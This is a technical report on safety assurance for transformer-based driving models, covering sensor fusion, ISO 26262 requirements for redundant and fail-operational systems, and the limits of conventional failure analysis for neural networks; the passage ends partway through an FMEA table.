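# Safety assurance for transformer-based driving models: sensor redundancy and fail-operational design

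## How a transformer-based car perceives the road, and what can fail

Automated cars perceive their surroundings with cameras, radar and LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), and an onboard computer turns the data into steering, braking and acceleration. In recent designs, transformers, the kind of neural network that also underlies large language models, do much of that computing. Safety assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that such a car is acceptably safe in a stated use. It has to cover cases where a camera fails, a chip returns a wrong number, or fog hides a pedestrian from working sensors.

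When perception fails, a car without an attentive driver to take over must keep steering and braking until it has stopped somewhere reasonably safe, so it needs more than one way of perceiving the road. Engineers disagree about where that redundancy belongs. Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, would build it into a single model that combines data from all the sensors. Others want separate systems with an external check, and some developers rely on cameras alone.

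### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour, edges and brightness in fine detail, so software can read street signs and traffic lights from its images. It does not measure distance, so a network has to estimate depth from the images. Darkness, glare, rain and fog degrade them.

LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of its laser pulses, and produces a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives its typical range as 50 to 150 metres. The unit on the *nuScenes* test cars had 32 laser beams, scanned the full circle 20 times a second and measured distance to within 2 centimetres. LiDAR works as well at night as by day, but fog, rain and snow scatter its pulses. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, lists dark and mirror-like objects among those that LiDAR detects poorly.

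Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures an object's speed directly from the change in frequency of the radio waves the object reflects, but it captures little detail. In the data of Caesar and colleagues, an object 50 metres away produced at most about 10 radar returns, while LiDAR could place up to 100 points on an object at 80 metres. Metal reflects radar strongly, but wood barely reflects it. Signals that bounce off several surfaces can also make radar detect objects that do not exist, called ghost targets.

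Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate camera performance as poor in rain and fog, LiDAR performance as medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar performance as high in both. Weather does affect radar, although *AD²* describes it as independent of weather. *RAF* (2026), a study of sensor fusion in bad weather, shows both LiDAR and radar points becoming very sparse. Water or dirt on a radar's cover also weakens its signal.

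Many of the measurements in this field come from nuScenes, the dataset that Caesar and colleagues recorded in Boston and Singapore. It holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, from cars with six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars, and annotators marked the objects with 3D boxes twice per second. Researchers score detectors on ten classes of object. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground. Average precision then summarises, for one class, how many real objects the detector finds and how few false ones it adds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over the ten classes and over four distance limits: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives mAP half the weight and divides the other half among five average errors, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing:

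NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))]

In an early comparison, Caesar and colleagues tested a LiDAR detector, PointPillars, against a camera detector, MonoDIS. Their mAP was almost equal, at 30.5% and 30.4%, but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. The camera detector misjudged velocity by 1.55 metres per second on average, against 0.32 for the LiDAR detector, and NDS gives no velocity credit for errors above 1. The gaps within individual classes were larger. LiDAR did better on pedestrians (59.7% against 37.0%), but it scored only 1.1% on bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser points, against the camera's 24.5%. Part of the bicycle gap arose because MonoDIS had extra training on rare classes. Detectors have improved greatly since 2019, but mAP still has a weakness as safety evidence, because a respectable average can include a class that the detector almost never finds.

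### From raw data to braking

Suppose a car is driving through a city at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The cameras produce images, the LiDAR produces a point cloud, and the radar produces a few returns, each with a speed. These formats do not match, because a LiDAR point marks a position in space and a pixel gives only a direction from the camera.

Each type of data, or modality, therefore first passes through an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns raw data into feature vectors. A feature vector is a list of numbers whose meaning comes from training and which people usually cannot interpret directly. The space of all such vectors is called a latent space. When several encoders produce vectors in the same latent space, it is called a shared latent space, and a single network can combine their features.

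Driving models commonly arrange the features on a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid around the car. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this for cameras and LiDAR. Camera features are harder to place, because a pixel could belong to an object at any distance along its line of sight. The network estimates a probability for each of 118 depths between 1 and 60 metres and spreads the pixel's features along the line in proportion to those probabilities. Six cameras produce about two million points per frame, and the software sums the features of the points in each grid cell. For LiDAR, the encoder sorts the points into boxes 7.5 centimetres wide, computes features and flattens them along the vertical axis.

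Both sets of features now lie on the same grid, and a fusion network combines them. The camera's depth estimates are imprecise, so its features for the pedestrian may be slightly offset from the LiDAR's. Liu and colleagues correct for this with a convolution, an operation that mixes each cell with its neighbours. Output layers then mark the likely centre of each object and estimate its size, heading and velocity. The whole computation took 119 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.7 metres.

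This is intermediate fusion, which Wei and colleagues call the most widely used method. In early fusion the software merges raw data before it extracts features. In late fusion each sensor produces its own list of objects, and the software merges the lists.

*BEVFusion* uses a transformer only to encode the images. Other designs also use one for the fusion itself, and there the data take the form of tokens. Ivanovic (2024), in *Revolutionizing AV Development with Foundation Models*, defines a token as a unit of information from any modality. It may stand for a patch of an image, a piece of a LiDAR scan or the car's own planned path. Transformers combine tokens by an operation called attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write as:

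Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For each token, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables that hold these vectors, one token per row, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains a score for every query-key pair. A high score means the two vectors point in similar directions. Scores tend to grow with d, which makes training difficult, and dividing by √d counteracts this. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then replaces each token with a weighted average of all the values.

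If the token for the spot where a pedestrian stands has scaled scores of 2 for a camera patch, 1 for a cluster of LiDAR points and 0 for a radar return, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new description of that spot therefore draws mostly on the camera. The scores and weights change with the scene.

The softmax in attention never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so a useless token still contributes a little unless the designer masks it by setting its score to minus infinity. One attention layer also connects every token with every other, whereas a convolution reaches only nearby cells and needs many layers to span the grid. Attention can therefore relate a distant radar return to a faint shape in an image, but the same connections mean that a corrupted token can affect the whole output.

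Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's robotaxis go from perception to planning. One encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time for quick reactions. A second model, which handles images and language, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this model can prompt a detour even though the lane is clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate a trajectory, which is the path and speed the car should follow. A separate validation layer checks the trajectory. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the decoder should predict a path across the lane and generate a trajectory that slows the car, and the control software then applies the brakes.

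### Modular and end-to-end software

Older driving software has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers can inspect what passes between them, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. However, according to *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), the interfaces become hard to manage, and an error in one module cascades into the next. An end-to-end model is a single network that developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands. It avoids hand-built interfaces, but its internal steps are opaque, which makes failures hard to analyse. Hybrid designs keep recognisable modules inside a network that developers can still train as a whole.

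Waymo has moved towards the hybrid. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the old collection of specialised modules unmaintainable at scale and rejects a pure end-to-end network as a black box. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, like its rivals Tesla and Wayve, now controls its cars with a model trained end to end. The two accounts are compatible because "end to end" describes how Waymo trains the network, which still produces readable objects and road features that other software can check.

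Waymo calls its network a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The company adapts the same model to drive, simulate traffic and judge driving. The adapted models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and runs those in the car instead.

### Three kinds of failure

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is the main safety standard for electronics in cars. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, and grades the rigour required by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. It deals with two kinds of failure.

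A random hardware failure occurs unpredictably during the life of a part and follows a probability distribution. For example, a timing circuit in one car's LiDAR might break, causing the unit to drop frames. Engineers can't predict which car will be affected, but they can estimate the failure rate across a fleet with reasonable accuracy, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*.

A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance. For example, a programming error in a radar's built-in software could make it overflow its memory when too many objects are in range. Every car with that version of the software has the same fault, and a busy enough junction will trigger it in any of them. The remedy is to correct the design or the process that let the error through.

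In the remaining case, the car fails even though nothing is broken. For example, it can miss a pedestrian in fog while its camera and LiDAR perform exactly as specified. This is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in what the system can do, and it is covered by a different standard, ISO 21448, also known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality).

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, draw the same boundary for sensors, assigning hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448. They also describe faults that combine several causes. A LiDAR may still have enough range with either a weakening laser or light fog, but not with both.

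How much redundancy helps depends on the type of failure. A second LiDAR of the same model protects well against a broken circuit in the first, but does little against fog or a software error that affects both units. When several elements fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A sensor that works on a different physical principle offers better protection, provided that its software does not reintroduce a shared cause of failure.

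### When switching off is not safe

For many machines the right response to a fault is to stop. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and classify systems by what they do after a fault:

- A fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a defined condition that is safe.
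- A fail-degraded system continues its function safely, but with less than its normal performance.
- A fail-operational system continues safely with at least its normal performance.

Electronic steering with two motors is one example. A motor that develops a fault stops exerting force, which makes that motor fail-safe, but it can shut off safely only because the other motor keeps steering. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the remaining motor can supply all the force the car needs, and fail-degraded if that motor is weaker but still strong enough to steer safely.

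If a driving system switches itself off, nothing else can drive the car unless a person is ready to take over. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres per second. If its heading is off by one degree when the computer shuts down, it drifts sideways at about 0.6 metres per second and, with 85 centimetres to spare, leaves its lane in under a second and a half. Automatic braking in a straight line is not much better. At a moderate 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 12 seconds and about 217 metres to stop, which is beyond the range of most LiDAR, and the road may curve or traffic may be in the way. Emergency braking shortens the distance but leaves a stationary car in a fast lane. To stop safely, the car must keep perceiving and steering while it brakes.

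Who must react to a fault depends on the car's level of automation, as defined by the engineering association SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in at once. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it, so the system has to keep driving during the handover. At level 4, the system must handle the fault itself and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Stolte and colleagues point out that a safety argument cannot rely on the driver as a fallback at level 4 or above.

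They also found that the literature uses "fail-operational" in conflicting ways. Several publications apply it to a system that keeps only a core function going until it reaches a safe state. Kirchner and colleagues also apply it to a system that continues with degraded but acceptable performance. This wider sense fits sensor loss better, because a car that loses its LiDAR has less information and will seldom perform as well as before. It must still perceive enough to finish the manoeuvre.

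Even a completed stop may not be safe. Standards differ on whether a minimal risk condition counts as a safe state, and Stolte and colleagues conclude that it does not necessarily, since the remaining risk may still exceed the accepted threshold. They also conclude that labels such as "fail-operational" hold only for particular combinations of faults. A car may be fail-operational when one camera fails but unsafe when the power supply to all its cameras fails, and one such uncovered combination invalidates the label for the whole car.

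## What ISO 26262 requires of redundant and fail-operational systems

A manufacturer that calls its car fail-operational has to show which faults the car can tolerate and how it has guarded against the others. ISO 26262 sets most of the rules for showing this. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics that suits industrial plants whose protection system can be separate from the equipment. According to ISO's guidelines, this separation is not always possible in a car, because the car's safety depends on how its control systems behave.

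### From a hazard to a safety goal

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They describe what the car might do wrong, leave the cause aside, and pair the behaviour with driving situations in which it could hurt someone. If the car fails to brake for an obstacle, the collision is the same whether a programming error or a broken chip lies behind it. They then rate each pair on three scales:

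- Severity (S0 to S3) measures how badly people would be hurt. S3 includes fatal injuries.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) measures how often the driving situation arises, regardless of how often the fault occurs.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) measures whether the people involved could still avoid the harm by reacting in time. C3 means that they probably could not.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. If none of the ratings is zero, the result depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality processes are enough.

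*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) works through a version of the braking hazard. The framework underpinned BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the example, a vehicle has stopped partly inside the lane, the car in front steers around it, and the automated car must brake. The example assumes, with deliberately simplified numbers, that this happens once in 50 hours of operation (E2), that a car that does not react always collides (C3), and that one collision in ten is fatal (S3). These ratings add up to 8, so the safety goal of avoiding a collision with a partially blocking vehicle receives ASIL B.

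The same failure would rate higher in a city, where a car has to brake for something on almost every trip. Exposure would then be E4, and the rating would be ASIL D. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) also assigns ASIL D to vehicle guidance as a whole.

Engineers turn the safety goal into a functional safety concept (what the system must do to achieve the goal), then a technical safety concept (how hardware and software will do it), and finally detailed hardware and software requirements. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the goals it serves.

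An attentive driver lowers the ASIL ratings. Werling and colleagues use the example of a lane-keeping system at level 2 or below. The driver cannot control a violent steering error, so it needs an ASIL D safeguard, but a simple limit on steering force is sufficient and needs no perception. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, so these usually rate only QM. At level 3 and above, the system cannot rely on the driver to correct errors, so every component that detects a danger or reacts to it, including the neural networks, must meet the full rating.

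Braking for no reason is also a hazard, with its own safety goal and ASIL. A car that brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle misses fewer real obstacles but stops more often for obstacles that aren't there. In the BMW example, the radar, camera and LiDAR each feed a separate channel, and the car makes an emergency stop only if at least two of the three channels request one.

### Splitting a requirement between redundant elements

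Some components cannot reach the ASIL that the analysis assigns to them. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives typical reasons: the component is too complex, the work would cost too much, or its developers did not follow ISO 26262. ASIL decomposition is the standard's remedy. Engineers give the same requirement to two redundant elements and develop each with less rigour than a single element would need. An ASIL D requirement can be split in three ways:

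- ASIL C(D) + ASIL A(D)
- ASIL B(D) + ASIL B(D)
- ASIL D(D) + QM(D)

The letter in brackets records the original level because some requirements still depend on it. Under ISO 26262, confirmation measures, such as reviews and audits of the safety work, follow the level of the safety goal.

In the D + QM split, one element must meet the whole safety requirement. A developer could leave a large neural planner at QM(D) and add an emergency-braking function at ASIL D(D), but that function would have to detect the obstacle and stop the car without relying on the planner.

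Decomposition is valid only if each element can meet the original requirement alone and the two elements are sufficiently independent. If engineers cannot assign the requirements to independent elements, the requirements and the elements both inherit the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

BMW could not use decomposition because it requires each element to meet the safety requirement on its own, and no perception channel does so every time. If the requirement is to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and place them to within 1 metre, intensive testing will always turn up cases where the channel fails. Werling and colleagues therefore kept every channel at the original ASIL. A lower ASIL for each channel might seem justified because the car acts only on two matching requests, so a software or hardware error in one channel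 does not affect its reaction.

Werling and colleagues suggest analysing numerically how software faults and performance limits interact, and note that the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions, for instance in a revised standard. A manufacturer might instead argue that ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance from its scope, so a channel need only meet the requirement when conditions are within its ability. Werling and colleagues' reading would affect separate channels and encoders inside one model alike, since neither a camera nor a radar detects every obstacle. A radar path cannot share responsibility for stopping at red lights at all, because radar does not detect colour.

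An element that both paths depend on keeps the full ASIL of the safety goal, because its failure would make both paths fail. In BMW's example, the voter that counts the braking requests keeps the safety goal's ASIL B. If camera and radar paths share an ASIL D requirement, whatever combines their outputs must meet ASIL D. In a fused transformer, the fusion network is the shared element. The encoders that feed it could take lower ASILs only if they met the independence condition, which is in dispute.

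D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who both took part in developing ISO 26262, found in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that some companies apply the method in ways that do not fit its intent. They trace part of the problem to bottom-up design, in which designers combine components that already have an ASIL to reach a higher one. Two ASIL B computers can form an ASIL D system only if each can perform the whole function alone and no plausible event would disable both.

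### What counts as independent

A cascading failure occurs when the failure of one component causes another to fail. For example, if a fault makes the radar software write into the camera software's memory, the camera software may fail too. In a common-cause failure, a single event directly disables several components, as when the radar and camera both stop because their shared power supply drops out.

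Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between two elements can violate a safety requirement. Independence, which ASIL decomposition requires, is stricter because it also rules out common-cause failures. Freedom from interference is enough when software of different ASILs runs on one computer. For example, the entertainment system must not overwrite the braking software's memory or use up its processing time, but a power cut may stop both if something else handles the loss of braking.

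Engineers demonstrate independence through a dependent-failure analysis. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes the aim of this analysis as finding single events or causes that could defeat independence and violate a safety goal. In practice, the team lists everything the two elements share, traces how a failure there could reach both, and adds a countermeasure for each path. For a camera channel and a radar channel, the list might include the power supply, the clock that synchronises the sensors, the compiler and the training data. In BMW's example, the developers train the three channels on separate datasets and check the training tools for errors that could reach the car. ISO 26262 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" independence, so the outcome depends heavily on engineering judgement.

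Some shared causes of failure lie outside the car. Werling and colleagues describe a design in which the brakes stop the car if the steering control fails. On a slippery road both may fail together, because the loss of grip that makes the steering ineffective also lengthens the braking distance.

Independence has a large effect on the numbers. In another of their examples, three sensors meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the chances of a miss as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability is:

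p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The calculated failure rate is about one in 90,000 encounters. To support the same estimate by testing the complete system, BMW would need roughly 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as much data. But suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 is hard to detect for a reason that affects two of the sensors at once. The car would then fail at least once in 10,000 encounters, about nine times the calculated rate, and a test with 1,000 pedestrians would probably not reveal this shared weakness.

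Identical copies do not meet the independence condition for design faults. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures because both elements have the same faulty behaviour. Two copies of a neural network with the same weights produce the same output from the same image, so if one misses a pedestrian, the other does too, and comparing their outputs does not reveal the error. ISO gives the example of a system that compares readings from two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the error. Duplicate computers, like duplicate LiDARs, still help against random hardware failures.

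### Hardware failure targets

For random hardware failures the standard uses numerical targets, which for ASIL D are:

| Metric | What it measures | ASIL D target |
|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | Share of the hardware failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal through one fault alone | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | Share of the remaining failure rate that does not stay hidden until a second fault occurs | at least 90% |
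| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures | Average rate at which hardware failures violate the safety goal | below 10⁻⁸ per hour |

Werling and colleagues give the hourly figure, as does *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*. The two percentages appear in *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, an unsigned online guide, and match the values generally used in the industry.

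Suppose that the safety-related parts of a driving computer together fail 1,000 times per billion hours. The 99% single-point target allows at most 10 of those failures to violate the safety goal directly. Of the other 990, at most 99 may remain hidden. The hourly target sets nearly the same limit for a computer of this size, fewer than 10 violations per billion hours. A larger computer with 5,000 failures per billion hours could meet the single-point target with 50 direct violations, but that would be five times the hourly limit. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour corresponds to four dangerous hardware failures a year.

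Manufacturers must calculate the failure rate for ASIL C and D, though In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262* notes that the standard also accepts other methods. The calculation is optional for ASIL B, and BMW's example omits it.

Decomposition does not relax any of these targets. ISO's definition of decomposition excludes the requirements for random hardware failures, and D'Ambrosio and Debouk likewise restrict it to systematic failures. According to FS Micro's *Article #56*, a consultant's blog post, a microcontroller at QM(D) has no safety requirements for systematic failures but must still meet the ASIL D hardware targets.

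Redundancy makes the targets easier to reach. If either of two paths can brake the car, a broken chip in one does not violate the safety goal by itself, so it is not a single-point fault. But if nobody notices the broken chip, it counts as a latent fault, and the car drives on with only one working path. A model that compensates for a failed radar therefore still needs a way to report the loss.

### How quickly the car must react, and for how long it may continue

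The fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the hazardous event that would follow if nothing intervened. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) divides the system's response into fault detection time and fault reaction time, which together must be shorter than this interval.

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 130 km/h with a heading error of one degree leaves its lane about 1.3 seconds after the computer shuts down. Suppose a monitor waits for five abnormal results in a row before declaring a fault, to avoid false alarms. If the computer needs 119 milliseconds for each result, as *BEVFusion* did, and handles them one after another, detection takes 0.6 seconds. A backup then has about three quarters of a second to take over the steering.

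A central computer can shorten these delays because data pass through fewer units. It also becomes a single point of failure, so designers have to add redundant hardware and software.

If the car cannot reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant interval, it must switch to emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps it safe until it does. The standard limits this mode to the emergency operation tolerant time interval. The limit matters because a car that has lost one of two channels depends entirely on the other, which may have a lower ASIL. If the surviving channel's hardware fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it fails is about one in six million during a one-minute stop, but one in a thousand over another 100 hours of driving.

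### Availability in the 2018 edition

The first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, did not fit fail-operational systems well. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the standard as designed mainly for functions that stop producing output after a fault, on the tacit assumption that the vehicle is then safe. That assumption does not hold for an automated car. The first edition did include redundancy among its software methods. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces a table that lists independent parallel redundancy as "highly recommended" for ASIL D, and graceful degradation, in which the software keeps the most important functions running, as highly recommended for ASIL C and D.

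The second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, added guidance on fault tolerance. ISO also reworded its definition of availability, which now means that a product can perform its function whenever needed, under specified conditions and throughout its intended life. A robotaxi needs to be able to perceive and brake whenever required, so losing that ability is itself a hazard.

Part 10 of ISO 26262, a set of guidelines, has a clause on systems whose availability is safety-related. Its topics include the driving states in which a function must remain available, how to prevent hazardous events and continue operating after a fault, and decomposition in fault-tolerant systems. The guidelines explain the standard but add no requirements, and if they conflict with another part, that part prevails.

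The standard therefore leaves the architecture largely to the manufacturer. Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, calls it a process framework that specifies what companies need to do but not necessarily how. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) concludes that redundancy is inevitable if a highly automated car must tolerate any single electronic failure, and that it must extend to the steering, brakes, sensors and control algorithms. That conclusion leaves open whether the redundant perception should be several channels or one model with several encoders, and either design would have to pass the same analysis of dependent failures.

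### The third edition

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation but is not scheduled to appear before 2028. In early 2024 Ward expected publication in the last quarter of 2027. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the training company Omnex, puts the second draft in the last quarter of 2026, the formal draft for international comment a year later and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The comment period on a working draft of the vocabulary part closed on 3 March 2026. The part with the rules for decomposition and dependent failures is also under revision.

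Working drafts circulate within the standards committees, so little is publicly known about their content. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute, lists Part 3, now called "Concept phase", under the working title "Product development at the item level". An item is the system, or combination of systems, to which a company applies the standard. Ward explains that the concept of an item needs attention because the standard arose when braking and steering were distinct systems, and with central computers it is less clear where an item ends and how to demonstrate freedom from interference.

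UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would adapt the software requirements of Part 6 to trained models, extend an annex on configuring them and add guidance on training data. The company also listed fail-operational design among the topics the edition needs to cover, and said that such systems typically achieve both safety and availability through independent hardware. It wrote this before the formal project began, and work since then has not resolved all of these issues. In July 2026 Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in neural networks, as a gap for the committees to address, along with handover to the driver and the assessment of risk while the car is running. Manufacturers now developing a fused transformer must work from the 2018 edition, supplemented by ISO/PAS 8800, a separate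 specification for AI in road vehicles.

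## Why transformers fit badly with established safety analysis

Under ISO 26262, engineers trace each safety requirement to the software that fulfils it, then test that software. For a conventional braking function, a safety goal leads to a requirement, such as requesting full braking when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, and a programmer writes a few lines of code for it. A reviewer compares the code with the requirement, a tester tries cases on both sides of 1.5 seconds, and a tool records which code the tests have run. If a crash later reveals an error, engineers can find the line and correct it.

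With a neural network, this sequence fails as early as the coding stage. Suppose the requirement is to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres. The program multiplies matrices, and no line of it deals specifically with pedestrians. Whether it recognises one depends on millions of learned numbers called weights. Each weight contributes to many detections, so engineers cannot assign particular weights to the requirement, and retraining the network to fix one missed pedestrian may make it miss a cyclist. Engineers can instead link the requirement to training images and test results, but those cover only the examples that somebody collected.

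Structural test coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends a strict form of it, in which the tests show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code brakes when there is an obstacle ahead and the speed is above 5 km/h, one pair of tests must differ only in the obstacle and another only in the speed. This is informative because programmers put different behaviours into different branches of the code. A network runs nearly the same multiplications for an empty road as for a child on a crossing, so a test with a single image can run nearly every line and still reveal almost nothing about the weights. Researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's neurons a test set activates, but a neuron that responded correctly to one pedestrian may not respond to the next.

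### How attention spreads a local fault

Traceability and coverage are problems for every neural network. Attention adds another problem because it lets every token influence every other. In the earlier example, the token for the spot where a pedestrian stands gave weights of 0.67 to a camera patch, 0.24 to some LiDAR points and 0.09 to a radar return. Suppose a radar fault raises the radar's score from 0 to 4. The weights become 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The camera and LiDAR still deliver correct data, but their combined weight falls from 0.91 to 0.16.

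If a fault distorts the description of one spot in one layer, that description supplies a key and a value to all the other tokens in the next layer. The fault can therefore reach the whole output within two layers, whereas a convolutional network would need many.

The fault may do no harm, because training can teach a network to give implausible tokens so little weight that the output hardly changes. But engineers cannot achieve freedom from interference by keeping the sensors' data apart, as they can with ordinary programs, because in a fused transformer the radar is meant to influence how the network interprets the camera. They would have to show that the network blocks harmful influence while letting useful influence through, whether the harm starts with a dirty lens or a flipped bit in memory.

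### Attention maps as explanations

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews the evidence against using attention weights to explain a transformer's decisions. The weights are easy to draw over an image, but a high weight on a pedestrian may not mean that the car brakes because of the pedestrian.

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues studied models with attention on several text tasks. They compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and the two often disagreed. They then searched for attention weights as different as possible from the original ones, and found weights that focused on other words but left the output almost unchanged. An attention map alone therefore does not show what a decision depended on. These networks were simpler than a driving transformer and none handled road scenes,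 so the result is indirect evidence about cars. Still, an engineer who wants to use an attention map in a safety case would need other evidence that the map is right.

Attention maps are harder to read in later layers, where each token already holds a mixture of many inputs. A high weight on the pedestrian's token there no longer means that the network is using the pixels at that spot. A method called attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers to trace them back to the inputs. It matches the model's predictions on text better than raw attention does, but on images it leaves out other paths through the network and may highlight two dogs when the model has identified only one.

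A map may also hold for only one input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2, a language model in which each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Earlier research had assigned two of these heads the same role, spotting a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would keep attending to the same word if the input changed slightly. They succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other.

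Newer methods train a simpler network to stand in for part of a model and express its state as features that people can name, but these methods are fragile too. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences while keeping their meaning. In one case, the strongest features for the word "culture" switched from growing a pathogen to office life. Across five families of language models, the 20 strongest features before and after replacing one word with a synonym had an average overlap of between 0.37 and 0.79, where 1 would mean the same 20. Some of this instability came from the model itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of these edits.

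### Failure analysis without clear parts

Conventional safety analysis relies heavily on two methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the parts of a system, list how each can fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from an accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *HySAFE-AI*, published in July 2025, Pitale and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Nvidia, give three reasons why both methods break down for large AI models:

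- Both methods need parts that either work or fail. A network represents a scene as continuous numbers spread over many units, and a failure appears as a statistical deviation. A slightly distorted vector for a pedestrian may be harmless, or it may be just enough to stop the detection.
- Both need a traceable chain from cause to effect. In a network, millions of parameters interact and no clear chain exists.
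- Both assume that a part behaves the same way over time. A network's behaviour depends on the preceding inputs and on the surroundings, so the same component may work in one street and fail in the next.

None of these reasons depends on attention, and all three apply to deep networks in general.

Pitale and colleagues adapt the two methods. They first require enough access to the model's architecture to name its internal parts. They demonstrate the approach on a reference design that combines parts of GAIA-2, Wayve's 8.4-billion-parameter model for generating driving video, and GenAD, a similar research model. The design perceives the road only through cameras, so it is not an example of sensor fusion.

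An encoder compresses the frames from several cameras by a factor of 32 in space and 8 in time. A generative stage starts from noisy vectors and refines them step by step into a prediction of how the scene will develop. This stage consists of a "latent denoiser" and a U-Net, with attention restricted to earlier frames. A small planner turns the result into a path of, for example, six waypoints, and a decoder can convert the same vectors back into video. Text, such as a command to turn, can steer the prediction.

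Once these parts were named, the team could fill in an FMEA table. Each failure gets a score from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and the product of the three scores is its risk priority number. Some parts are quantised, meaning they store numbers less precisely so that the model fits on a car's computer.

| Part and failure | Effect on the road | Severity × occurrence × detection | Proposed measure | New number |
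|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised denoiser invents objects | Phantom pedestrian on a highway | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | Monitor calibrated for quantisation | 63 |
| Attention over time misjudges motion | Wrong prediction of other vehicles in bad weather | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | Consistency checks on trajectories | 63 |
| Training data out of date | New types of scooter or bicycle missed | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | Regular updates with new data | 54 |
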